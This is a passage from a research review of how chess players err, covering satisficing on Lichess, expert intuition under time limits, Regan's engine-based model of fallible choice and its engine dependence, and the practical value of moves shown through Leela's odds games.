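The model treats the effect of complexity as random error, equally likely to raise or lower a player's estimate of a move. The experiment does not establish this, because the error rate would also rise if most players misjudged the same complex moves in the same way. Participants gave about 87,000 answers on a pool of 30,000 moves, or roughly three per move, which is too few to show how players divide on any particular move. But pairs of answers about the same move, pooled over thousands of moves, could show whether errors cluster on certain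 moves more than complexity and chance would explain.

### Taking the best move or the first good one

Players have to choose a move even when their impressions are noisy. Economists usually assume that people pick the option that seems best to them. In the 1950s Herbert Simon proposed that people often "satisfice" instead, considering options one at a time and taking the first that seems good enough. Salant and Spenkuch found a way to distinguish the two by looking at how the complexity of one winning move affects how often players choose the other winning moves.

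Suppose a player has three winning moves, each with a true value of 10. Two are simple, and the player sees their value almost exactly. The third is complex, and the player's estimate of its value has a standard deviation of 10. A satisficer considers the moves in random order and accepts the first one that seems worth more than 5. A maximizer compares all three and picks the one that looks best.

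| | Complex move | Each simple move |
|---|---|---|
| If all three were simple | 33% | 33% |
| Satisficer | 23% | 38% |
| Maximizer | 50% | 25% |

The maximizer picks the complex move whenever they overrate it, which happens half the time. Overrating the move doesn't make the satisficer more likely to pick it, because a move worth 10 is already good enough, but they reject it when it seems to be worth less than 5. So making one winning move more complex should make the other winning moves more popular among satisficers and less popular among maximizers. The prediction for maximizers still holds if they compare only some of the legal moves.

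Salant and Spenkuch tested this on positions from every rated game between people on Lichess from January 2013 to August 2020. The positions had six or fewer pieces, and the player had at least one winning move and at least one blunder available. To exclude beginners, they dropped each player's first thousand endgame moves from winning positions. This left about 237,000 players with an average rating of 1733, of whom about 1% held a title.

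Players avoided complex wins. They chose the average winning move 17% of the time, but this fell by about 14 percentage points when mate was 18 moves (one standard deviation) further away. In contrast, they were more likely to choose a losing move when mate was further away. They chose the average losing move only 0.47% of the time, but about 13 extra moves to mate (one standard deviation) raised this by 0.19 percentage points, a 40% relative increase.

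When one winning move was more complex, players chose the other winning moves more often, as satisficing predicts. This was also true in positions with ten or fewer legal moves, in positions where every winning move was at least fifty moves from mate, and in games that gave each player at least 25 minutes. Salant and Spenkuch also tested each of the 61,337 players with at least a thousand recorded choices separately, and rejected maximizing at the 5% significance level for more than 80% of them.

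Among winning moves at the same distance from mate, players avoided those with greater width, which leave the opponent more replies. These moves tend to lead to faster wins, because the opponent has more chances to choose a poor defence. This helps to rule out the possibility that players avoid moves with a long distance to mate simply because those moves usually take longer to win.

A stronger objection is that the test assumes complexity makes a player's impressions more variable without changing their average. A player who compared every move but marked down the ones they couldn't fully calculate would also prefer simple wins. This caution could be sensible, since a fallible player may later spoil a complicated win. The data are therefore strong evidence that players do not take their impressions at face value and pick the highest, but weaker evidence that they stop at the first satisfactory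 move. On either explanation, their choices make complex winning moves look worse than they are and complex losing moves look better.

NBER's *Decision-Making Lessons from Online Chess* (2022) summarizes an earlier version of the study, which also examined skill and time. Titled players made fewer mistakes than others, but only when all the winning moves were fairly complex. Longer games reduced the harm from complexity, especially for better players. The number of legal moves made no difference as long as the proportions of winning, drawing and losing moves stayed the same.

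### Evaluating whole positions in five seconds

In *Intuition in chess*, Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues (2023) tested how well players can judge middlegame positions at a glance. They recruited 63 players, including eight rated above 2700, a level only 39 people in the world had reached at the time. The players saw each of 56 positions from professional games for five seconds, then rated it on a seven-step scale from a decisive advantage for Black to a decisive advantage for White. The error was the number of steps between the player's answer and the evaluation of the chess engine Fritz 12.

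| Group | Average rating | Average error in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate masters | 2106 | 1.58 |
| Masters | 2314 | 1.52 |
| International players | 2486 | 1.39 |
| World-class players | 2691 | 1.17 |

The positions were divided equally among the seven steps, so answering "equal" every time without looking at the board would have given an average error of 12/7, or 1.71. Candidate masters beat this by only 8%, and world-class players by 32%. The comparison shows how much error is left in an expert's first impression, although players had only five seconds and an ordinary sample of games would not contain an equal mix of verdicts.

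A player's rating explained 44% of the differences in average error between players. On the line that Chassy and colleagues fitted, the error fell by about 0.07 steps for every 100 rating points. The average error also rose with complexity, from 1.31 steps in positions with about 16 pieces to 1.50 in positions with about 25. On the same line, that increase is equivalent to a drop of about 260 rating points.

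Errors were largest in positions where one side had a decisive advantage. Chassy and colleagues suggest that experts know these positions less well because they rarely need to study them in detail. The scale may also contribute. Players can't rate a position above the top step, so every error there is an underestimate, and players who hedge toward "equal" will do worst at the two ends. Some of the measured error also comes from Fritz 12, which is much weaker than current engines, and from where the experimenters set the boundaries between steps.

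Two older experiments gave players more than five seconds. Dennis Holding allowed three minutes per position in 1979, and Neil Charness allowed ten seconds per endgame position in 1981. Chassy and colleagues report that stronger players evaluated positions more accurately in both, but neither included anyone rated 2000 or above. Because the players and positions differed, we can't tell from the three experiments how much more accurately a given player would evaluate a position with three minutes instead of five seconds.

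### First thoughts and final moves

Researchers need both an early and a late answer from the same person to measure what thinking adds. In 2012 Jerad Moxley, Anders Ericsson, Charness and Ralf Krampe gave players five minutes to find the best move in a tactical position and asked them to think aloud. This let them compare the first move a player mentioned with the move the player finally chose. The stronger group had an average rating of 2194 and the weaker group 1836.

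In both groups the final moves were better than the first ones, especially in difficult positions. Vidulich and Tsang (2026), in *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, report how often players kept their first idea:

| | Easy positions | Difficult positions |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger players | 73% | 22% |
| Weaker players | 50% | 25% |

Both groups usually abandoned their first idea in difficult positions. The stronger players were more likely to keep it in easy positions, which makes sense if their first ideas were more often good enough.

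Move quality was also more closely related to skill after players had time to think. Chassy and colleagues note that the quality of the first move accounted for 7.8% of the variation in players' skill, and the quality of the final move for 15.2%. Stronger players are therefore better partly because of how they use the five minutes, so a rater's first impression reflects only some of the expertise they could bring to the task.

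*When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (2022) extended the comparison to stronger players. Its 34 participants had 15 seconds to choose a move, 45 seconds to list alternatives, and another four minutes to reconsider their choice. Two grandmasters, with help from an engine, rated the moves from 1 to 5. The average rating rose from 3.05 for the quick choices to 3.36 for the slow ones.

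The ten masters, whose average rating was 2506, did not improve with more time, while the two weaker groups did. This does not reliably show that the best players' first thoughts are as good as their considered ones, because the experiment used only four positions and the difference in improvement between the groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Larger comparisons of grandmasters' games show a benefit from more time.

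### When players choose to think longer

Professionals, like the amateurs whom Anderson and colleagues studied, tend to do worse on the moves they think about longest. In *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions*, Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2026) compared each player's moves within the same game, using more than 215,000 professional moves. In classical games, where players have at least two hours each, every additional minute spent on a move was associated with a 2.3 percentage point lower chance of playing the engine's first choice. In blitz, where they have three to ten minutes for the whole game, every additional second was associated with a drop of about one percentage point.

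Slower moves still tended to be worse after Sunde and colleagues controlled for how much an engine had to search, how far the best move stood above the second best, and how much time was left. Players with more time left on the clock made slightly better moves. Thinking longer apparently makes up for only part of the difficulty that prompts it. If raters behave the same way, a slow judgment usually means the comparison was hard, and it deserves less confidence than a quick one.

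Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, asked whether players spend their time where it helps. They estimated the benefit of thinking for moves from 12.49 million Lichess games. In each position, Stockfish picked one move after looking one move ahead and another, sometimes the same, after looking 15 ahead. The benefit was the difference between the two choices in the chance of winning, as evaluated by the deeper search.

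Players thought longer when thinking could help more. In games with ten minutes per player, they spent about 6.7 seconds more on moves where thinking could add 40 percentage points to the chance of winning than on moves where it could add nothing. In one-minute games, the difference was about 0.67 seconds. Stronger players adjusted their time more, though Russek and colleagues call this difference modest. NDpatzer points out in *Science of Chess* that, in the same data, players rated between 1000 and 1200 showed almost no reliable adjustment.

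Players can't know in advance whether thinking will change their mind, so Russek and colleagues calculated a second measure, which is high when several moves look similar in value and a deeper search might reorder them. This measure predicted thinking time better than the actual benefit of thinking did. Players spent longer on such positions even when the first move was the best. They seem to respond to their own uncertainty, which is a useful but imperfect guide to where they are likely to be wrong.

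### How much of the error is haste

The effect of haste is easier to measure by changing how much time players have. An early comparison used Garry Kasparov's matches against several strong opponents at once, which left him little time for each move. Fernand Gobet and Simon argued in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* that he played only slightly worse than usual, and that rapid recognition of familiar patterns must therefore account for most of his skill. According to Vidulich and Tsang, his performance fell from a rating of 2750 to 2646. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 2750 would score about 65% against one rated 2646. The loss is small relative to the range of skill among all chess players, but critics noted that it would take Kasparov from first in the world to about 60th.

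Another early study, in which two grandmasters judged the moves, found that masters played as well at about five seconds a move as in slow games. As Gobet recounts in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst objected that these judgments failed to distinguish the masters from much weaker players even in slow games. The masters' chess ratings implied that they would beat those players in almost every game. The study had only three players in each group, but it is a reason to be cautious about using expert opinion to grade other people's choices when results or engines are available.

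In 2003, Chabris and Hearst used an engine to compare games between the same top grandmasters at different speeds. They counted moves that the engine scored at least 1.5 pawns below its own choice. Players made 5.02 such moves per 1,000 in classical games, with about three minutes per move, and 6.85 in rapid games, with less than 30 seconds per move. In blindfold games, where players could not see the position and played at about the rapid speed, they made 7.63 per 1,000, which was not reliably different from the rapid figure.

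They considered the effect of speed substantial. Gobet replied that players had lost more than five-sixths of their time and made only 36% more large errors, a smaller increase than he would expect if their skill rested mainly on calculation. He also objected that the statistical test treated moves as independent, although one error can lead to another, and warned that a few players may have made most of the errors.

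Vidulich and Tsang found a larger effect when they compared games that differed more in speed and counted small errors. They studied 20 grandmasters, with an average rating of 2671, who played in both a standard and a blitz tournament at Wijk aan Zee in the Netherlands. In each of the 104 pairs of games, the same opponents played once at about 3 minutes per move and once at about 7.5 seconds per move. The players lost an average of 0.20 pawns per move in the standard games and 0.38 in blitz, according to the engine Fritz 9. They made errors on 20% of moves in the standard games and 27% in blitz, and the blitz errors were also larger.

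With six times as much thinking time, grandmasters still made 73% as many large errors, and with 24 times as much, their average loss was still 53% as large. On these figures, haste accounts for between a quarter and a half of the error in fast games.

The true share of error that survives unhurried thought could be smaller than the 53% and 73% suggest, for two reasons. First, slow games also have deadlines. In world championship matches that required 40 moves in the first 150 minutes, Vidulich and Tsang found that the average loss per move rose steadily from move 21 to move 40, then fell sharply once the players had more time. Second, mistakes by the older engines count as player error at any speed.

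Experts still make mistakes when they have unlimited time, however. Composers of chess studies have no clock, yet tablebases refute some of their published solutions. Extra time probably removes mostly calculation slips, which differ from one player to the next. It does less to correct a mistaken belief that players share, because they still hold it when they look again. If so, giving raters more time would reduce their total error but make a larger proportion of it systematic. None of these experiments tests this directly. To do so, researchers would have to give many players the same positions with less and more time, and check whether the players' mistakes agree more often when they have more time.

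## Elite chess games scored by engines

The most direct way to find out whether experts share mistakes would be to show many of them the same position. Game records don't allow this because middlegame positions rarely recur in tournament play. But researchers can work out how often a player of a given strength would choose each move if mistakes were purely random, then look for departures from that pattern in real games.

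Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist and international chess master, has spent two decades on a model of this kind. Regan (2026) recounts in *Chess Research and Public Interests* that he started after a rival's manager accused Vladimir Kramnik of using an engine during the 2006 world championship match. To judge such accusations, he needed to know how often an honest player would pick the engine's move without help.

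### A model of fallible choice

The model in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (Regan and Haworth, 2011) assumes that players are more likely to find the best move when it is much better than the alternatives. If five moves are almost equally good and the rest are far worse, each of the five should get about 20% of the choices. Predicting a choice therefore requires the values of all the reasonable moves, while earlier studies had evaluated only the engine's top move and the move played. Regan and Haworth ran the engine Rybka 3 to depth 13 on up to 50 moves per position, in over 6,000 games between players with nearly equal ratings. They left out the first eight moves of each game and positions where one side was more than three pawns ahead.

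They turn these values into probabilities in three steps. The first is to measure how far each move falls short of the best one. If v₀ is the value of the best move in pawns, vᵢ is the value of another move, and both favor the same side, the scaled gap is

δᵢ = | ln(1 + |v₀|) − ln(1 + |vᵢ|) |

The logarithm makes a given difference count for less when one side is already well ahead. The second step converts the gap into a number between 0 and 1, using two parameters that describe the player:

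yᵢ = exp(−(δᵢ/s)^c)

The third step gives the probability of each move as a power of p₀, the probability of the best one:

pᵢ = p₀^(1/yᵢ)

The value of p₀ is whatever makes all the probabilities add up to 1.

For a player rated 2500, s is about 0.10 and c about 0.50. Suppose this player has only two legal moves, which the engine rates at 0.00 and −0.50. The scaled gap is ln(1.5), or 0.405. Dividing by s gives 4.05, and taking the square root (because c is 0.50) gives 2.01. So y is exp(−2.01), or 0.134, and 1/y is about 7.5. The probabilities of choosing the better and worse moves are then p₀ and p₀^7.5, which add up to 1 when p₀ is 0.80, so the player chooses the better move 80% of the time.

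The same half-pawn mistake becomes more likely when the position is lopsided:

| Better move | Worse move | Chance of choosing the worse move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | −0.50 | 20% |
| +2.00 | +1.50 | 28% |
| −2.00 | −2.50 | 30% |

Regan and Haworth call s "sensitivity" and c "consistency". A player with a small s notices small differences between moves. When the gap equals s, y is 0.37 whatever the value of c. A higher c makes moves with gaps larger than s less likely and moves with smaller gaps more likely, so a player with a high c makes many small slips but few large errors.

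The table shows the values that Regan and Haworth fitted for games from 2006 to 2009, how often players played the engine's first choice, and the players' average error after the logarithmic scaling.

| Rating | s | c | Chose engine's first choice | Average scaled error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2700 | 0.078 | 0.503 | 56.3% | 0.056 |
| 2500 | 0.092 | 0.491 | 53.1% | 0.071 |
| 2300 | 0.108 | 0.475 | 50.3% | 0.088 |
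| 2100 | 0.134 | 0.486 | 47.7% | 0.102 |
| 1900 | 0.159 | 0.474 | 45.0% | 0.125 |
| 1600 | 0.165 | 0.431 | 42.9% | 0.137 |

Agreement with the engine varies little with skill. Players rated 2700 chose the engine's top move only 13 percentage points more often than players rated 1600, whom they would beat in almost every game. The stronger players' average error was less than half as large, so error size distinguishes the two groups much better than agreement does. The groups faced different positions because each played opponents of its own strength.

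The model predicted the share of first choices to within 1.5 percentage points at every rating. The fits for games from the 1970s and 1990s were similar, so the pattern is not limited to one generation of players. But Regan and Haworth had to fit s and c by an unusual method, which matches how often players choose the best move, the second best, and so on. The standard method, maximum likelihood, picks the parameters that make the observed choices most probable, but its predictions for the share of first choices and the average error were far off. With this much data, maximum likelihood should have worked if the formula were exactly right, so the formula is probably only an approximation.

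### What the model assumes about error

The best move is always the most likely choice in this model, because 1/y is never less than 1. If a thousand players followed the formula, their pooled choices would rank the moves in the engine's order. The model therefore has random error but no systematic error, which makes it a useful baseline. A consistent departure from it suggests a mistake that players share.

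Regan's formula also differs from the one that AI developers normally use. Bradley–Terry has a standard extension to more than two options, called softmax, in which the odds between two options depend only on their own scores. In Regan's formula, the odds also depend on the other options. The 2500-rated player in the example prefers the better of two moves by about 4 to 1. If the position also contains several other good moves, which lower the probability of the best move to 50%, the probability of the move that is half a pawn worse falls to 0.5^7.5, or 0.6%. The odds between the same two moves then rise to about 90 to 1, whereas softmax would keep them at about 4 to 1.

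Regan writes that softmax is used throughout AI but "does not work for chess". One reason may be that when a position has several good moves, a player has more chances to notice one that is better than a bad move. If Regan is right, scores learned from players' choices among thirty legal moves would not correctly predict which of two moves they would prefer in a direct comparison.

### Error grows with the advantage

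The logarithmic scaling came from a pattern in the data. Regan, Macieja and Haworth found in *Understanding Distributions of Chess Performances* that players who were 0.51 to 0.60 pawns ahead had almost double the average error of players in nearly level positions, and players who were behind by the same amount had more than double. This probably doesn't mean that strong masters really play half as well whenever they are half a pawn ahead.

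In a 2014 study, Regan and colleagues analysed 726,120 positions from 10,317 games, played in 208 tournaments between 2010 and 2012. They ran each position through four engines: Stockfish, Komodo, Houdini and Rybka. By all four engines' evaluations, players' error rose nearly in proportion to the advantage, whichever side had it. The proportional increase was about the same for stronger and weaker players. It was much smaller in games between computers, and a computer's error hardly rose at all when it was ahead.

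One explanation is that people perceive differences in relative terms. Shoppers will take more trouble to save $5 on a $15 calculator than on a $125 one. Similarly, half a pawn may seem like a lot in a level position and very little to a player who is already three pawns ahead.

Lorenzo Stedile proposed in a 2013 Princeton paper that the pattern comes from rational risk-taking. The curve relating evaluations to results is steepest when the game is level, so players should be careful in close games and can take more risks in lopsided ones. An engine counts a risky move as an error even if a human opponent would probably fail to refute it.

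Games between unequal opponents allow a partial test. A player facing someone rated 150 points higher expects to score about 30% from a level position. They reach 50%, where expected score changes fastest with the evaluation, when they are about a pawn ahead on Stockfish's scale. If players adjusted their risks to their real chances, the underdog should be most careful when a pawn ahead, and the favorite when a pawn behind. Regan and colleagues found that both made the smallest errors when the evaluation was zero, which supports relative perception.

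The test is limited because it assumes that players know how much a rating gap changes their chances, and because only 59,532 of the moves came from games with a gap of 150 points or more. The underdogs also made notably larger errors when they were ahead, which neither explanation clearly predicts.

The curve is almost straight near the middle, which is another reason to doubt that rational risk-taking fully explains the increase in error. In the version fitted for Stockfish, after adjusting for its larger units, an extra centipawn is worth only about 10% less to a player who is half a pawn ahead than to one in a level position. Such a small change in the stakes seems unlikely to nearly double the error. Regan and Haworth had expected the effect to appear only beyond an advantage of about a pawn, but it was visible all the way down to zero.

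A third possibility is that lopsided positions are harder to play. The computer games are only a partial check on this, because the computers played different positions. Under any of these explanations, a larger advantage makes players' errors larger but doesn't necessarily push players toward any particular move. Preferences between two very good options would then be noisier than preferences between two middling ones, but pooling enough judgments could still recover the right order.

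### Choosing between equal moves

In 8% to 10% of positions, an engine gives its top two moves exactly the same value but still has to list one first. Since the values are equal, players who choose one of the two should pick the first-listed move half the time, but they pick it about 58% of the time. Pooling does not remove this pattern, which is the closest that ordinary games come to a preference comparison.

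In *Statistical Pitfalls and Lessons from a Model of Human Decision-Making at Chess*, Regan (2016) jokingly compares this to a test of extrasensory perception, because the players seem to guess an arbitrary detail of a computer's output. He compared tied moves with moves that differed slightly in value, again counting only cases where the player chose one of the top two:

| Difference between the top two moves | Players who chose the first-listed move |
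|---|---|
| None | 55–59% |
| 0.01 pawns | 53–55% |
| 0.02 pawns | 58–59% |
| 0.03 pawns | 60–61% |

The preference between equal moves is therefore about as strong as the preference for a move that is two centipawns better, and slightly stronger than the preference for a move that is one centipawn better.

This happens because of how engines sort moves. An engine searches in rounds, first looking one move ahead, then two, and so on. After each round it sorts the moves by value, and a move overtakes another only if its value is strictly higher. Suppose move A is worth 0.30 and move B 0.10 after eight rounds, and both are worth 0.20 after twenty. A was ahead when they tied, so it stays first. As Regan (2014) explains in *Computer and Human Preference Divergences at Chess*, the first-listed move is usually the one that looked better in a shallower search. People also search less deeply than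 engines, so they tend to prefer the same move.

This would also account for the odd result at 0.01 pawns. A first-listed move that finishes 0.01 pawns ahead may have overtaken its rival only in the last round, after looking worse for most of the search, including the shallow rounds. In a tie, the first-listed move can't have overtaken the other in the last round.

The effect does not disappear with skill. Regan found roughly the same 58–42 split at every rating above 2000, while players rated around 1050 split 55–45. Weaker players presumably choose more randomly, or see so little that even a shallow search does not capture what attracts them. If so, training makes players more consistent, including in their preference for moves that look good at first. Recruiting better players, or more of them, would not bring the split closer to 50–50. A reward model trained on these choices would learn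 to rate the first-listed move higher.

The 58% is an average over many positions, so players might split 50–50 in most ties and 90–10 in a few. The engine's values are also estimates, so some tied moves may differ in true value. Regan measured the order of the list directly and inferred from it how the moves looked earlier in the search. A more direct test would group tied moves by their values at each depth and check whether the preference grows with the difference in value at shallow depths.

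### Moves that look better or worse with deeper search

Regan and his doctoral student Tamal Biswas studied these changes in value in two 2015 papers. Some moves "swing up" as the search deepens, such as a sacrifice that looks bad until the engine finds what it gains. Others "swing down", such as a tempting capture that leads into a trap. Regan defines a move's swing as the average, over all search depths, of how much further the move trailed the best move at that depth than at the final depth. A move that trails by 0.80 pawns for the first ten of twenty depths, and is then level with the best move, has a swing of 0.40.

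Swing strongly affects even the best players. In *Quantifying Depth and Complexity of Thinking and Knowledge*, Biswas and Regan proposed several measures of how deep and difficult a decision is. According to Regan's *Depth of Satisficing* (2015), players rated about 2700 found the best move 70% of the time when it had a swing of 0 to 1 on Biswas's scale, but only 30% of the time when the swing was 4 to 5. Regan reports that computers are largely immune to the effect.

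This departs further from random error than the 58–42 split, because the best move gets only 30% of the choices. But it does not show whether the other 70% are spread over many moves or fall mostly on one attractive alternative, which pooling would then rank first.

A move from the 2008 world championship match shows how an attractive alternative can mislead an expert. Kramnik, playing Viswanathan Anand, captured with his knight, although Anand's queen could then take the knight. A beginner might have rejected the capture for that reason. Kramnik had apparently seen that he could win the piece back with a rook move that attacked the queen and a knight behind it, leaving him a pawn ahead. The engine Stockfish 6 also rated the capture as bad at first, then as good from search depth 9 to 14. At depth 15 it found a knight sacrifice by Anand that would let one of his pawns promote. Kramnik had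 missed the sacrifice, and resigned once Anand played it.

Moves like this could help explain why stronger players blunder more in some endgames, as Anderson and colleagues found. A losing move that looks bad at shallow depths and good at moderate ones will tempt players who are strong enough to see its apparent merit but not strong enough to see why it loses. Nobody seems to have checked whether the losing moves in those endgames follow this pattern.

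### How deep players' mistakes are

Biswas and Regan also use search depth to measure where players stop looking. If the engine rated a mistaken move best until depth 15, as in Kramnik's case, they assume that the player did not see past depth 14. They call this the depth of satisficing, after Simon's term. Their second paper, *Measuring level-K reasoning, satisficing, and human error in game-play data*, applies this measure to large collections of tournament games.

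The data included over 1.08 million moves from more than 17,500 games played between 2010 and 2014. For each rating group, Biswas and Regan took the moves whose engine value fell as the search deepened, and plotted the average value of these mistakes and of the best moves at each depth. The mistakes scored higher at shallow depths, and at some depth the two curves crossed. *Depth of Satisficing* reports that this depth rose steadily with rating, from near zero for novices to just above 10 for the best players. It was greater in moves 9 to 25 than in moves 26 to 40, when players are often short of time. The increase with rating appeared with both Stockfish and Komodo.

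The crossing is partly a selection effect, since a move that swings down must have looked better earlier in the search. The relation with rating is more informative because it shows that stronger players' mistakes take more analysis to expose. Anyone checking expert raters' work would therefore need to look further than the experts did, and a quick check would mostly find the weaker raters' mistakes.

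Regan originally expected depth to be a property of the player, so his first model gave each player a habitual depth that varied randomly from move to move. *Depth of Satisficing* reports that he could not fit this model reliably and that the fitted depth often drifted toward zero, however good the players were. Biswas's approach treats depth mainly as a property of the position. In this approach, Kramnik had a reason to stop because the capture kept looking good for six rounds of search, rather than happening to think less deeply on that move.

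The revised model keeps s and c and adds a third parameter, h, for how strongly a player responds to swing. It replaces the gap δ with δ + h × swing. A move that ties with the best but looked worse early in the engine's search now counts as slightly inferior, so the model reproduces the preference for first-listed moves. It still uses no information about chess beyond the engine's values.

### How the results depend on the engine

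The main patterns hold for more than one engine, though the numbers are less stable. In the 2014 study, error grew with the advantage under all four engines. Regan found the preference between tied moves first with Rybka 3 at depth 13 and later with Stockfish and Komodo at depth 19 or more.

Regan and Haworth's fits to games from 1976 to 1979 gave players rated 2600 an s of 0.094 and a c of 0.543. Regan later used the much stronger Stockfish 11 to analyse a 1979 tournament in Montreal, where the players' average rating was 2621, and got an s of 0.041 and a c of 0.385. The two sets of values are not comparable because the engine and the model both changed, with the model now including h, so the lower values do not show that the players were more sensitive and less consistent.

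Within one tournament, s and c can suggest differences in style. Anatoly Karpov and Mikhail Tal shared first place at Montreal. Karpov had the lower s (0.016 against 0.026), which fits his reputation for exploiting small advantages. Tal had the higher c (0.365 against 0.307), so the model predicts fewer large errors from him, although he was famous for risky attacks. But one tournament is too small a sample to say much about either player. Regan estimated from their moves that Karpov performed at a rating of 2625 ± 155 and Tal at 2730 ± 185.

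Even the engine's settings affect how often players match its first choice. An engine can evaluate every reasonable move fully, or concentrate on its top move and examine the others only enough to reject them. Regan found that players at every rating chose the engine's first choice 2 to 3 percentage points more often under the second setting. He thinks this setting makes it harder for a move whose evaluation improves late in the search to replace the top move, so the engine's choices look more like a person's.

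Search depth can also change which positions appear to lead to large errors. Regan used the engine Komodo 9.3 to count large errors by players rated 2600 to 2850 in about 5,000 slightly worse positions and about 5,000 slightly better ones.

| Search depth | Large errors when 0.21–0.30 behind | Large errors when 0.21–0.30 ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 7 |
| 15 | 13 | 2 |
| 20 | 18 | 1 |

At depth 10, these players seem to err about equally often whether they are slightly ahead or slightly behind. At depth 20, nearly all the errors come from players who were slightly behind. Regan suggests that a player who was slightly ahead can often still force a draw by repeating moves, so the mistake loses only a small advantage, while a player who was already behind does not have that option. A shallow search may miss these drawing lines and would then count a loss that never happened against the player.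 However, the counts are small, and Stockfish 7 showed a clear difference even at depth 10.

The biggest difficulty is that early engines were not much better than the players whose moves they scored. In *Understanding Distributions of Chess Performances*, Regan and colleagues fitted a straight line relating players' expected error to their rating. The line reaches zero error at a rating of 3571, which they took as a rough ceiling for perfect play. But the error is measured against Rybka 3 at depth 13, so a player who always agreed with Rybka would also have zero error. Regan and Haworth estimated that Rybka played at about 2650 to 2700 at that depth.

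The line's estimate for this imaginary player is therefore about 900 points too high. Equally strong judges can also disagree often, since players rated 2700 were about as good as Rybka at depth 13 but chose a different move from its first choice 44% of the time.

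## When departing from the engine is not a mistake

Some of this disagreement with engines may be deliberate. An engine evaluates a move by assuming that both sides will keep playing like engines, whereas a human player faces another person and has to find the next moves without help. *Human and Machine Intelligence in n-Person Games with Partial Knowledge* (Ismail, 2022) describes this as a common limitation of purely engine-based measures, and notes that top players sometimes choose an inferior move on purpose to improve their chances of winning.

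### Practical value

The practical value of a position or move is the score a player can expect from it, given who is playing and how much time they have. One move can have a higher practical value than another but a lower true value.

Suppose a player in a drawn position has two moves. Move A trades into an endgame that both players are certain to draw, so its practical value is 0.5. Move B sets a trap. One reply refutes it and wins, and every other reply loses. B's true value is therefore a loss, and a tablebase would count it as a blunder. But if the opponent finds the refutation with probability q, the practical value of B is 1 − q. B is worth 0.7 against someone who finds the refutation 30% of the time, which makes it the better choice, but only 0.1 against someone who finds it 90% of the time.

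The player's own limits matter too. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (Barthelemy, 2025) models the chance of finding the best move rather than the second best as 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/Δ₀)), where Δ is the difference between the two moves in centipawns and Δ₀ is about 10 for experts and 100 for beginners. Suppose an engine's main line is eight single moves long, and each move is 50 centipawns better than the alternative. Two experts would play out the whole line 95% of the time, and two beginners only 2% of the time. The engine's evaluation of the first move assumes that the rest of the line will follow, so it is a poor guide to what a beginner can expect.

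Moves that are worse between two strong players can be better when weak players make half of the moves. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) tested this with teams that each paired a strong chess program with Maia, a program that imitates players rated around 1100. A coin flip before each move determined which partner would make it. One of the strong programs chose its moves by allowing for the chance that Maia would play next. Its team scored 66% against a team led by Leela Chess Zero, one of the strongest chess engines, but the program scored only 14% against Leela in ordinary games without partners.

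### Winning with a piece missing

A player who starts without a rook is almost certainly lost against perfect play, although nobody has proved it. In November 2025, Leela played 31 odds games, starting each without a rook, against members of a Jerusalem chess gathering whose average rating was 2166. The players had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds per move, and could win prize money. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), Leela won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5. The practical value of the starting position was therefore about 0.71 for Leela, while its true value was almost certainly 0. Nobody beat Leela with an accuracy below 97% on Lichess's measure, and some players lost with 90–92%.

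Leela has also played some of the world's best players. The scores below come from the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025), Kaufman in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, and Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026).

| Opponent | Leela's handicap | Opponent's time | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joel Benjamin, 2025 | Knight | 60 minutes + 30 seconds per move | 3.5 out of 8 |
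| Fabiano Caruana, 2025 | Knight | 3 minutes + 2 seconds per move | 8.5 out of 9 |
| Hikaru Nakamura | Rook | 3 minutes + 2 seconds per move | 9.5 out of 14 |
| Jeffery Xiong, 2026 | Queen for a knight | 3 minutes + 1 second per move | 14 out of 34 |

Xiong was the only player to finish ahead in the queen-for-knight challenge, although several other grandmasters tried. Leela scored over 86% against strong titled players in the first 300 or so games, which were played at a slightly faster speed.

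Practical value also depends on which player has the worse position. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) gives the results of two earlier matches at knight odds. In the games with three minutes per player, a regular Leela network scored 1.5 out of 6 against David Navara in March 2024. That December, a network trained for odds games scored 8 out of 10 against Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost identical to Navara's.

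The way an engine searches also matters. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) compares two search methods in games that Leela started without a queen. The ordinary method focuses increasingly on the opponent's best replies as the search grows. After a small number of visits to a position, Joshi's method stops updating its estimate of how the opponent will reply, so it continues to allow for the opponent's mistakes. The table shows how often each method won against the same opponent.

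| Positions searched per move | Ordinary search | Search allowing for mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With the ordinary method, searching 20,000 positions gave worse results than searching 800. Every move loses against perfect defence, so a search based on near-perfect defence provides little basis for choosing the moves that are hardest for a person to answer.

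These matches are an extreme case because Leela is far stronger than its opponents. A player has less reason to expect an opponent of similar strength to miss a refutation.

### Equal evaluations, unequal results

In games between people, two positions with the same evaluation can also have different practical values. Regan and colleagues found that human players score 2–3% less from a given evaluation when it is their turn to move than when it is their opponent's. This effect holds for almost any size of advantage, depends little on either player's rating, and is absent in games between computers. Their explanation is that the player to move has the first chance to make a serious mistake. Such mistakes happened on about 4% of moves in their data.

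However, this effect can't justify departing from the engine's choice. The opponent moves next whichever move a player makes, so all the options gain about equally. Practical value gives a reason to prefer one move only if people's scores differ between positions with the same evaluation and the same player to move.

Park (2026), in *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, found that positions an engine rates as roughly equal can favor one side when humans play them. Park took 1,661 opening positions that Stockfish 18 rated within 10 centipawns of equal. Together they came up 16.1 million times in a sample of Lichess games from October 2025. In each position, Park compared White's actual results with those predicted by the players' ratings, and the two typically differed by about two percentage points. Some positions favored White and others Black, and the side that did worse also spent longer thinking.

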